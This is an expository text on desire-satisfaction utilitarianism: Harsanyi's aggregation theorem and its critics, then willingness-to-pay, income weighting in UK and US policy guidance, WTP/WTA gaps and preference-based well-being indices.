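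This connects the theorem to utilitarianism, but it can also count against utilitarianism. Suppose that people really are as cautious about their welfare as the square roots imply. Two people can have 4 units each, or take a gamble with equal chances that both get 10 or both get nothing. Both prefer the certain 4, since √4 = 2 is more than ½√10, or about 1.58. Expected total welfare is 8 if they take the certain option and 10 if they gamble, so a utilitarian who maximises it will impose a gamble that nobody wants. Fleurbaey and Mongin's assumptions rule this case out, but don't establish whether people are in fact this cautious. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen's charge that the theorem is irrelevant, not to have proved that utilitarianism is true.

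Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, reaches a similar result but is less enthusiastic about it. He combines Harsanyi's theorem with one about people's rankings of improvements, and proves that if both hold, utility based on gambles must match utility based on the strength of improvements. The two seem quite different, so he concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks.

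### Adding without gambles

Harsanyi also endorsed a third argument, first proved by Marcus Fleming in 1952, that doesn't involve gambles. It assumes that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, which outcome is better doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing. With some technical assumptions, this lets us build a social sum for three or more people.

The method uses one person's gain as the unit for measuring other people's gains. Suppose that giving Ann an apple is as good as giving Ben his first two bananas, and also as good as giving him three more once he has two. Five bananas are then worth two units to Ben. We can measure a third person's gains against the same apple, and the assumption ensures that the rate of exchange between Ann and Ben stays the same whatever the third person has. We can then compare outcomes by counting units.

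This avoids any dispute about risk, but it makes Sen's objection easier to make. The units measure how much each gain matters morally, not how much anyone wants it. A prioritarian who thinks Ben's first two bananas matter more because he has so little can build the same kind of sum.

### A fair chance

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that a social ranking should satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Suppose Ann and Ben want the same concert ticket equally, and giving it to either of them is equally good. The axioms then imply that tossing a coin for the ticket is no better than giving it to Ann. Yet the coin toss seems fairer, because it gives Ben a chance. The problem remains if Ben wants the ticket slightly more. If the strength of Ann's desire is 1 and Ben's is 1.01, a coin toss is worth 1.005 and giving the ticket to Ben is worth 1.01, so Ann gets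 no chance.

Harsanyi answered with what Gauthier reports as his general position, that moral choices should meet "at least as high standards of rationality" as private ones. Someone who is equally happy with tea or coffee gains nothing by tossing a coin between them. Likewise, a coin toss leaves society with one of two outcomes it already considered equally good. However, the person choosing between tea and coffee gets a drink either way, while Ben gets nothing if Ann gets the ticket. Ben therefore had a reason to want the toss, which the comparison with private choice leaves out.

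A utilitarian could instead say that a ticket won in a fair toss and a ticket handed over by a biased planner are different outcomes. If Ben has a desire of strength 0.1 not to be passed over without a chance, giving the ticket straight to Ann produces a lower total than tossing the coin. This reply keeps the axioms, but it protects only people who want fair treatment, and Ben may have learned not to expect any. Gauthier adds that the reply fails if the complaint is about how utilities themselves are distributed, because the displeasure that a distribution causes can't already be among the utilities being distributed.

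Egalitarians may also object to the first step of the proof, in which a toss that gave both people tickets or neither was as good as a toss for a single ticket. Ann and Ben have the same chances in both tosses, but they always end up equal in the first and never in the second. Someone who cares about equality of outcome may prefer the first, and so reject Pareto indifference for lotteries while accepting it for outcomes that are certain. But they would then have to rank one lottery above the other even though neither Ann nor Ben minds which one they face.

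### Bargaining instead of adding

Gauthier called Harsanyi's theorem "a stunning demonstration" and compared its importance to that of Arrow's theorem. He accepted the axioms for individuals and the Pareto condition, but saw no reason why moral preferences should have the same structure as one person's preferences. A moral theory has to identify acceptable options in each situation, but it can do this without ranking every option on one scale, for example by selecting what an impartial arbitrator would propose as a fair compromise.

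Harsanyi replied that if Mr Carter needs consistent preferences as a private individual, he needs them just as much when he acts as president. Gauthier agreed that presidents should be rational, but thought that an arbitrator who follows a sound theory of bargaining is just as rational as someone who maximises. In his view, one person's preferences don't give rise to separate claims, because the same person gets whatever satisfaction results. Ann and Ben do have separate claims, because Ben gets no satisfaction from Ann's share.

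This also affects a dispute about equality. Harsanyi thought it made sense for an extra pound to matter less to someone who is already rich, but not for an extra unit of utility to matter less to someone who already has a lot. Gauthier agreed about a single person, but thought that applying the same rule across people assumed what Harsanyi had to prove, that moral value is the sum of individual utilities. Gauthier was not a strict egalitarian, however, because he thought that if one person gets 1 unit either way, it is clearly better for the other to get a million than 1.

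Suppose Ann and Ben can run a business together, and both get 0 if they don't. Plan P gives Ann 10 and Ben 1, while plan Q gives each of them 5, measured in a common unit. A utilitarian chooses P, by 11 to 10. But Ben has good reason to insist on Q, and Ann has good reason to accept it rather than get nothing. Gauthier thought ethics should begin from this kind of mutual advantage. If everyone ends up worse off when each pursues their own interests, they all have a reason to accept constraints, but not to accept a smaller share just because it makes the total larger.

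The objection is weaker if people don't know which side of such deals they will be on. Suppose another plan, R, gives Ann 1 and Ben 10. A coin toss between P and R gives each of them an expected 5.5, which is more than Q gives, so both would agree to toss. Over a long series of deals that favour each of them equally often, both would also do better by always choosing the largest total. Bargainers and utilitarians can therefore often agree. But if the largest total always favours Ann, Ben has no such reason to accept it.

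Bargaining has a weakness too, because its result depends on what people can get without an agreement. A person who can contribute nothing has little to bargain with, however strong their desires. Utilitarians count those desires fully, which seems more impartial than giving people only what they could have negotiated.

### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of a lottery. People often don't, and they may then agree on a choice for incompatible reasons. Suppose Ann and Ben are considering a bet on whether it will rain on Saturday. The winner gains 2 units and the loser loses 3. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain and bets on it. Ben thinks the chance is 20% and bets against. Each of them expects to gain:

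**0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1**

Both prefer to bet, so by the Pareto principle the bet is better. But whatever the weather, one will gain 2 and the other will lose 3, so a planner who weighs them equally knows that the total will fall by 1. The planner can approve the bet only by giving one person more than one and a half times the other's weight and also leaning towards that person's forecast.

Pitis points out that the theorem can still apply if the planner gives everyone the same probabilities and asks what they would then prefer. If the planner thinks there is an even chance of rain, for example, each person expects to lose half a unit, and both should refuse the bet. A utilitarian who counts only informed desires may already accept this approach. But the Pareto condition then concerns what people would prefer if they agreed with the planner, not what they actually prefer. This respects their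 wishes less, and the planner can't use it to persuade critics who trust their own forecasts.

### When people discount the future differently

Disagreement about how much the future matters causes another problem, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Pitis illustrates it with a person who combines two aims, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but each day's delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each day's delay reduces its value by only a tenth. If we add the two values, we get these totals for plans that start today and go on forever:

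| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person will face the same choice with the same numbers and again decide to play for one more day. They end up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

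The same thing can happen to a planner who adds up two people's utilities. Pitis mentions a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, who may not be equally patient. He proves that if a ranking has to work for any combination of discount rates and give everyone some influence, it can't satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference and also let the planner keep to its own plans. The problem doesn't arise when everyone has the same discount rate.

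The difficulty comes from using the same weights every day. Viewed from today, tomorrow's play counts for 0.5 of its value and tomorrow's work for 0.9. When tomorrow comes, both count in full. To keep to the plan, the planner has to remember the original ratio and keep giving play only five-ninths of its former weight relative to work. After ten days, the relative weight of play has fallen to about 0.3% of its original value, so if Bob wants play and Alice wants work, Bob's desires will soon hardly matter.

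Pitis accepts that the weights should depend on what has happened before, and suggests compromises that give up some consistency to be fairer to later generations. The planner could instead impose one discount rate on everybody, as with beliefs, but that would be harder to defend because impatience needn't rest on a factual error.

### Weaker kinds of agreement

Recent work has changed the Pareto condition to fit people whose preferences are incomplete or unstable. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, consider people who sometimes can't say which of two lotteries is better. Each person has a set of scales instead of a single one, and ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on every scale. This would suit someone who wants tea more than coffee but has no exact strength of desire for either.

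The ordinary Pareto condition doesn't cover some of these cases. Suppose Ann prefers policy A to policy B, and Ben can't compare them. They don't both think A is better, but neither thinks B is at least as good as A. Kurata and Nakamura propose that society shouldn't rank B at least as high as A either.

Their theorem requires at least one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way without any doubt. Given this, for every way of picking one scale from each person's set, the planner must have a scale that is a weighted sum of those picked. Earlier economists had shown that under the ordinary condition, each of the planner's scales must be a weighted sum of scales from people's sets, but the planner can ignore most of the possible combinations.

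Suppose Ben is sure that X is worth 0 to him and Z is worth 1, but thinks Y could be worth anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Ann still rates Y at 0.6. If the planner gives them equal weight, the total for Y ranges from 0.8 to 1.4, while the total for X is 1. The ordinary condition would let the planner assume that Ben's rating is 0.8 and choose Y. Under the new condition, a planner who uses equal weights throughout has to consider the whole range, and so can't rank X and Y. This seems right if Ben has no settled desire, but it means society will often have no best option.

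Kurata and Nakamura also examine a much weaker condition. If everyone prefers A to B, society must not rank B at least as high as A, but it may leave the two unranked. Only one of the planner's scales then has to be a weighted sum of individual scales, and the others need have nothing to do with what people want.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey apply the condition to choices instead of preferences. They let people's choices vary from one occasion to the next, and require the planner to choose A more often than B if everybody else would. They extend this requirement to other statements about how often people choose each option. The planner's choice probabilities are then a weighted average of everyone's, which doesn't require comparing how strongly people feel. In the kindergarten example, a planner who gave the five children equal weight would choose the extra toys over the cure four times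 out of five.

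## Measuring desire satisfaction in economics and policy

When officials decide whether to build a road, the economists who advise them try to estimate how far it would satisfy people's preferences. They look at what people buy, what they pay and what they say in surveys, because von Neumann-Morgenstern scales aren't available for the people who live near the road.

### Explaining choices and judging outcomes

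In the economic theory of choice, many claims about how people choose are also claims about how they rationally ought to choose, as *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* points out. Welfare economists go further and use the preferences that explain a person's choices to judge how well that person is doing.

Harsanyi thought these two uses call for different preferences. To explain behaviour, economists need the preferences people act on. A utility function is only a convenient way to write these down, and he thought economists could, with some inconvenience, restate all of modern economics without it. To judge welfare, they need informed preferences. For example, if Ron has pneumonia and asks for a useless medicine, a company forecasting the medicine's sales should count his request, but a health ministry should not. In practice, economists often estimate one set of preferences from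 purchases and use it for both purposes.

### Whether the claim is empty

Adrian Piper argues in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* that utility maximisation is an empty explanation if it is supposed to cover everything people do. If there are no limits on what people can want for its own sake, we can explain any behaviour by attributing a suitable want, so the claim that people always maximise their utility excludes nothing. If a man gives his savings away, we can say he wanted to help others, and if he burns them, we can say he wanted to see them burn. Piper adds later in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that the same problem arises both when utility means happiness and when it means the satisfaction of desire.

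Economists often defend policies that let people choose for themselves by arguing that people's own choices satisfy them best. If "what satisfies people best" is defined as whatever explains their choices, this claim is true by definition and gives no reason to let them choose.

The usual reply is that the theory does exclude inconsistent choices. Suppose tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and a woman buys two packets of tea and four of coffee for £10. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys four of tea and two of coffee, again for £10. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £8. If her preferences stayed the same and she would rather have more than less, no ranking of the two baskets fits both purchases.

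Piper's answer, in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, concerns the condition "if her preferences stayed the same". Suppose Cyril chooses F over G, then G over H, then H over F. This looks like a cycle, but we can always say he changed his mind before the third choice, so no sequence of choices proves that someone was inconsistent. The psychologist Ward Edwards had dismissed this as a quibble in 1954, because experiments on choice would be meaningless unless we assumed that tastes stay constant during them. Piper thinks this concedes the point, since a theory that depends on the assumption no longer covers all behaviour.

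Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes replied that a choice is only evidence of a lasting disposition to choose. A cycle in Cyril's choices is then evidence that he is inconsistent, unless we learn that he changed his mind. Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that someone who changes his mind after every choice has a series of brief rankings, each consistent.

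The psychologist Amos Tversky remarked that changes of taste are a ready excuse only "in the absence of replication", which suggests a better answer. If Cyril goes round the same cycle twenty times, anyone who defends his consistency has to suppose that his tastes change whenever the experimenter shows him a particular pair, and then change back. That is possible, but we can check it in other ways, for instance by asking him. Consistency conditions are therefore testable when we can reasonably assume stable tastes, as we can for an afternoon's choices between mugs but not for a policy that changes what people want. Piper could accept this, since she argues against the claim that the theory covers all behaviour, and *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* allows that the theory may work well for investments, lottery tickets and insurance.

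But passing the test shows little about welfare. Jack, the smoker who would rather quit, could buy the same brand every day for forty years. His purchases would be consistent, and a utility function fitted to them would rank smoking above quitting. To conclude that the cigarettes made him better off, an economist must also assume that people's purchases reflect what is good for them, which no consistency test can establish.

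### Willingness to pay

Economists most often measure the strength of a preference by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something. Money provides a common unit for people who have never chosen between gambles.

Suppose a person who earns £100,000 a year would pay £1,000 to keep a woodland site private, and ten people who earn £10,000 a year would pay £50 each to open it. An economist who adds up the money will recommend keeping the site private, because £1,000 is more than the £500 the ten would pay together.

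However, what someone will pay depends on how much money they have as well as on how much they want the thing. For small sums, we can write:

**Willingness to pay = gain in welfare ÷ value of an extra pound**

To recover the gain in welfare, we have to multiply what each person would pay by the value of an extra pound to that person. A common assumption is that this value is inversely proportional to income, so that a pound matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. The totals are then:

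**Keeping it private: 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01**

**Opening it: 10 × (50 ÷ 10,000) = 0.05**

Opening the site is now five times as good as keeping it private, although nobody has changed their mind about the woodland.

On the same assumption, adding up money without weights counts a unit of the high earner's welfare ten times as much as a unit of anyone else's, so it is not neutral. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey judge a price change by the median amount that consumers could give up, but they note that much applied work uses the average by default. They credit Backus and colleagues with the argument that the average favours people with high incomes, and add that it can give inconsistent advice. Policy B can beat policy A when an economist compares each with the status quo, yet a move from A to B can still count as a loss. The average may therefore fail the consistency test even if every consumer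 passes it.

The best argument for unweighted money is that it identifies changes from which everyone could benefit. If the high earner paid each of the ten people £75 to leave the site private, the ten would get more than access is worth to them, and the high earner would pay £750 to avoid a loss of £1,000. But this is an argument for making the payment, since without it the ten people lose access to the woodland and get nothing in return.

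Weights also have a weakness, which is that they depend only on income. Some people with £10,000 a year have savings or few expenses, while others have an illness that makes them need each pound more. A planner who gives them all the same weight assumes they have equal capacities, which Robbins was willing to accept as a convention but not as science. People's preferences could not provide a rate of exchange between them, so the weights supply one by assumption.

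### Income weights in official guidance

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, includes a formula for these weights:

**Weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3**

Officials first adjust household incomes for size and composition, since a single person can live better than a family of four on the same income. If the adjusted national median is £35,000, the high earner's weight is about 0.26 and the other ten people's is about 5.1. Keeping the site private is then worth about £255 and opening it about £2,550.

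The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. Economists disagree about this figure. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, which have the following effects in the woodland example:

| Exponent | Value of £1 to a low earner, relative to the high earner | Value of opening the site, relative to keeping it private |
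|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1.3 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 16 |

Any exponent above about 0.3 favours opening the site, so here the disagreement makes no difference. It could easily matter in a closer case.

HM Treasury uses an exponent of 1.0 when it compares people living at different times. Future generations will probably be richer, so a pound should matter less to them, as it does to high earners today. If incomes grow by 2% a year, raising the exponent from 1.0 to 1.3 would lift a discount rate of 3.5% to 4.1% and reduce the present value of £1,000 in thirty years from £356 to £300. It is hard to see why the exponent should be different for comparisons between generations than for comparisons between people alive today.

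British officials don't have to use distributional weights in every appraisal, but when they do, they must also show the unweighted figures. The UK government also tells them not to reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio is low, since value for money also depends on risks, on who gains and loses, and on benefits nobody can price. Older guidance, quoted in a discussion paper on distributional weights for the Department for Transport, was more discouraging and called weighting "challenging" in practice.

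British appraisals also apply a kind of weighting that isn't in the formula. Suppose a safety measure lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and that high earners would pay £500 for it and low earners £100. Among 10,000 people it would prevent about one death. If officials used each group's own figures, they would value preventing that death at £5 million among high earners and £1 million among low earners. The Green Book instead uses a single value based on averages from representative samples. Most people would be appalled by using separate values, which suggests that they don't accept unweighted willingness to pay as a measure of how much is at stake for each person.

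American policy has changed twice in a short time. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guide for federal agencies on analysing regulations. The 2003 version called for agencies to describe who gains and who loses separately from the main totals. According to *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025), the November 2023 revision added the option of weights that reflect the value of an extra dollar at different incomes. The suggested exponent for these weights was 1.4.

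Supporters of distributional weighting, including the Washington Center for Equitable Growth in *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), argue that a weighted dollar represents the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. In *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, Blomquist preferred to base the main estimates on conventional market values and report the effects on particular groups beside them, so that decision-makers could see both.

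A stronger argument against weights than tradition is that they can justify wasteful transfers. With an exponent of 1.3, a planner who relied on weighted totals alone would take £1,000 from the high earner to give a low earner £60, even if the other £940 was wasted. If the government can redistribute income with less waste through taxes, it would do better to use taxes and choose regulations by unweighted totals. But this argument holds only if the government actually redistributes the money. An official who knows that it won't has no reason to ignore how much £50 matters to a low earner compared with £1,000 to a high earner.

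The option did not last long. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024. In January 2025 the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed the budget office to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, which the office did the following month. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, notes that a similar revision of Circular A-94, which covers federal investments, was still in force that May. She doubts that the wording of guidance matters as much as the argument over it implies, because agencies had often ignored the older requirement to study who gains and loses.

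The dispute continued into late 2026. In an article excerpted in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026), Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that the required analysis is useless for rules about taxes and benefits because it leaves out the reason for having them. Under this analysis, a rule that moves $1 million from one group to another and costs $50,000 to administer counts as a $50,000 loss, whichever group receives the money. Leiserson and Bryant propose exempting such rules from the requirement.

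### What people would pay and what they would accept

Willingness to pay measures what someone would give up to get a thing. An economist could instead ask how much money the person would accept to go without it. Standard theory predicts that the two amounts will be nearly equal for small sums and goods with close substitutes. The UK government treats them as two ways of expressing one value when it explains how to price travel time.

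Willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) are usually far apart. Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt combined the results of 76 studies in "A New Meta-Analysis on the WTP/WTA Disparity" (2014), which Robinson recommended to analysts in her comments on the draft circular. On average, people demanded a little over three times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The gap was larger for environmental and other public goods than for ordinary purchases.

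The gap can decide what happens to the woodland. Suppose everyone in the example would demand exactly three times what they would pay. If the site is private now, we ask what the high earner would accept to give up that privacy and what the others would pay for access. If it is open now, we ask the opposite:

| Site at present | High earner | Ten low earners | Higher unweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
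| Private | Would accept £3,000 | Would pay £500 | Keep it private |
| Open | Would pay £1,000 | Would accept £1,500 | Keep it open |

As with the Sunday shops, whichever arrangement is already in place comes out ahead, but here nobody has had time to get used to either one. The result depends on who we think already has a right to the site, which a measure of desire was not supposed to depend on.

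We can't correct for the gap by dividing every demand by three, as Jonathan Chapman and colleagues showed in "Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept Are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think" (2017). They asked about 3,000 American adults, with real money at stake, what they would pay for a lottery ticket and what they would sell one for. Across the whole sample, the two figures had a slightly negative correlation. Someone who asks a high price as a seller is therefore not especially likely to offer a high price as a buyer, so the two questions don't seem to measure one underlying strength of desire with a constant bias.

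Some of this may come from how people handle unfamiliar questions, as in the laboratory evidence on preference reversals. But people are no more familiar with the questions agencies ask in surveys, such as how much they would pay for a wetland or a small change in cancer risk. The UK government therefore tells officials to use surveys only when they lack good evidence from behaviour, such as how much more people pay for houses near a park or how far they travel to visit one. That evidence has gaps too, because house prices and travel don't show how much people want a forest to survive if they will never visit it.

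### Welfare without consistent preferences

In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to make welfare economics work even when people choose inconsistently. They distinguish the options a person has from the conditions of choice that shouldn't affect how good the options are, such as the order on a menu or which option is the default. They count *x* as unambiguously better than *y* for a person if that person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the conditions. If someone chooses *x* under some conditions and *y* under others, the method doesn't rank them.

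This ranking can't contain a cycle. If *x* were better than *y*, *y* better than *z*, and *z* better than *x*, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because one of the others would always be better. But people offered three options do choose one. Cyril's cycle among F, G and H therefore can't be a ranking of his welfare, and we must reject at least one of the three comparisons.

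With this method, a person's gain may be a range. Someone who would pay £50 for access to the woodland but demand £150 to give it up gains between £50 and £150. The ten people together gain between £500 and £1,500, while the high earner loses between £1,000 and £3,000. These ranges overlap, so without weighting we can't tell whether the gain or the loss is larger. If we weight by the inverse of income, the gain is between 0.05 and 0.15 and the loss is between 0.01 and 0.03, so opening the site is better whichever values in the ranges are correct.

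Leaving options unranked is honest, but unranked options can be very common. To reduce their number, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices people made under conditions that led them to misunderstand their options. In an experiment that Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft reported in 2009, sales in an American supermarket fell by about 8% when the price tags included tax. Shoppers generally knew about the tax but seem not to have thought about it when the tags left it out, so it seems reasonable to discard the choices they made with those tags.

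Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016) that economists have extended this kind of correction much too far. Many behavioural economists treat a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They attribute inconsistent choices to the shell and try to infer what the inner agent wants. But psychologists have found no such agent, and economists who appeal to one rarely explain how it would form its preferences.

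Their example is a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Even if he reasoned perfectly and knew everything about cake, fruit and his health, he might still want whichever he saw first. No fact or rule of logic determines how much a moment's pleasure is worth compared with a small benefit to his health, so his choices can depend on the display without any error in his reasoning. An economist who says that he "really" prefers fruit is either guessing or deciding for him what he should prefer.

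The criticism is persuasive in the cafeteria case but not in the supermarket case. A shopper who forgets the tax is mistaken about how much money she will have left, and we can say so without knowing what an inner agent would want. The criticism also applies less to Bernheim and Rangel than to most, because their basic method doesn't assume true preferences behind choices and would leave cake and fruit unranked. It becomes a problem for them only if they discard choices for reasons other than a factual mistake.

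### Indices built from stated preferences

Other economists no longer try to infer everything from prices. The UK government also allows officials to value a policy by its effect on how satisfied people say they are with their lives. The unit is the WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Analysts use statistical relationships, such as how much less satisfied unemployed people are than similar people with jobs, without asking anyone to price anything. Because a point counts the same whoever reports it, this method needs no income weights. But it measures satisfaction as a feeling or judgement, while a desire theorist wants to know whether people are getting what they want.

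Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and colleagues have tested how far people's choices differ from what they predict would make them happiest or most satisfied with life. In a study published in 2014, they surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. The rankings would help determine where the students spent the next few years. The students also predicted how happy and how satisfied with life they would be at each hospital. The trade-offs implied by these predictions, for example between prestige and other features of a post, differed substantially from those implied by the rankings. Predicted life satisfaction came closer to the rankings than predicted happiness did, but did not fully match them.

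In "Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction" (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot therefore proposed an index weighted by people's preferences. They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from the writings of philosophers, psychologists and economists. About 4,600 Americans then chose between pairs of options that differed slightly in a few aspects, such as somewhat better health with somewhat less free time. Some questions were about the respondents' own lives and others about national policies they might vote for. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much a small improvement in each aspect mattered relative to the others.

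These estimates serve as weights for people's ratings of their own lives. Suppose a woman's choices imply that a point of health is worth three points of free time. If her rating of her health falls by 4 over a year and her rating of her free time rises by 9, her index changes by:

**3 × (−4) + 1 × 9 = −3**

Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights, which gives some support to governments that track them. But aspects that governments seldom measure had weights at least as high, including the well-being of one's family, living by one's values, and freedom from injustice and abuse of power.

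This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the quantity desire utilitarians describe, but it has several of the problems discussed earlier. Because a family's happiness has a high weight, adding up the indexes of its members counts the same happiness several times. An index can also count one improvement twice when aspects overlap, as "health" and "overall well-being" do. People who ruin their health out of duty may gain points for living by their values.

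The choices are also hypothetical, so British officials would trust them less than house prices. But freedom from injustice isn't sold in any market, so it would often be left out if people weren't asked about it.

Members of the same group later studied the ratings themselves. In "What Do Happiness Data Mean?", Benjamin, Marc Fleurbaey and colleagues asked people what they were thinking about when they answered standard questions about well-being. People thought mostly, but not only, about themselves and the present, so their answers partly reflect other people's welfare and welfare at other times. An analyst who adds up these answers for everyone in the country, year by year, will count some welfare more than once.

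In 2023, Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Heffetz, Kimball and Jiannan Zhou studied another problem, which is that people may use the same rating scale differently, so one person's 7 may be another person's 8. In an online survey of about 3,350 people, they included extra questions that had the same objective answer for everybody, so differences in the ratings revealed differences in how people used the scale. These differences were substantial and related to characteristics such as age and education. Correcting for them changed the conclusions of some standard analyses.

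The correction makes it easier to tell whether two people are describing similar lives, but it doesn't show whether they want those lives equally strongly. Anyone who adds their indices together still has to decide how much a unit of each is worth.

### Preferences as evidence

Daniel Hausman argues more generally in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that economists should treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people, rather than treating the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. On his view, preferences are good evidence when people are well informed, judge well, and have mainly their own interests in mind. Someone who buys the same coffee every morning probably knows better than any official whether it is worth the price. When these conditions aren't met, economists should look for other evidence.

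This would restore something like the older attitude of Jevons, who, as Browning and Veit describe, turned to choices because he thought nobody could measure feelings directly. It also helps to explain why economists trust some valuations more than others. A man's willingness to pay £100 to protect a whale he will never see may be good evidence that he cares about whales, but it is poor evidence that the whale's survival makes his own life better. A villager who has learned to want little may offer almost nothing for a clinic, and Hausman's economist can say that her offer is poor evidence of how much the clinic would benefit her.

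A desire theorist who counts only informed desires can accept much of this advice. Harsanyi also treated actual preferences as evidence, though of what people would prefer if they knew more. But Hausman allows that a fully informed person's settled preferences about their own life can be mistaken about what is good for them, and Harsanyi would deny this.

Schwartz's complaint about corrected preferences seems to apply to Hausman too, since we can't tell when preferences are good evidence of welfare unless we know what welfare is. Hausman thinks we can manage without a complete theory, because people agree about many things that make a life go well or badly. This seems right, since doctors used thermometers long before physicists agreed on what heat was. But doctors could check one thermometer against another, and it is less clear what an economist and a villager should check their answers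 against if they disagree about how much a clinic is worth.

### Value judgements in the measures

Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, argues in *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017) that no measure of well-being can avoid such judgements. She calls an empirical claim "mixed" if at least one of its terms depends on a judgement about what is good. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is a mixed claim. Researchers can test it with data, but first they have to decide whether well-being means feeling cheerful, being satisfied with one's life or getting what one wants, and they can't settle that with data.

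Robbins wanted economists to keep such judgements out of their science. Alexandrova replies that without them there would be no science of well-being, only facts about moods, purchases and answers to surveys. She sees more danger in judgements that researchers hide or don't notice. In the woodland example, an economist who reports that keeping the site private is worth £500 more than opening it has decided that a pound counts equally for everyone, and has also decided who should have to pay whom, though neither decision is visible in the figure.

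She advises stating these judgements, checking whether the result depends on them, and consulting the people affected if it does. Checking can remove much of the disagreement. In the woodland example, anyone who weights money by the inverse of income will open the site, whether they ask what people would pay or what they would accept. People who use these weights can therefore agree on what to do even if they disagree about which question to ask, but people who disagree about whether to use weights at all cannot.

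Publishing weighted and unweighted figures together, as the Green Book requires, is a modest version of this advice. Consulting people is harder, because the high earner and the other ten will probably each prefer the weights that favour them. Officials could ask them to judge a similar site in another town, where they have nothing to gain. They might still disagree, and someone would have to decide whose view of the measure to use.
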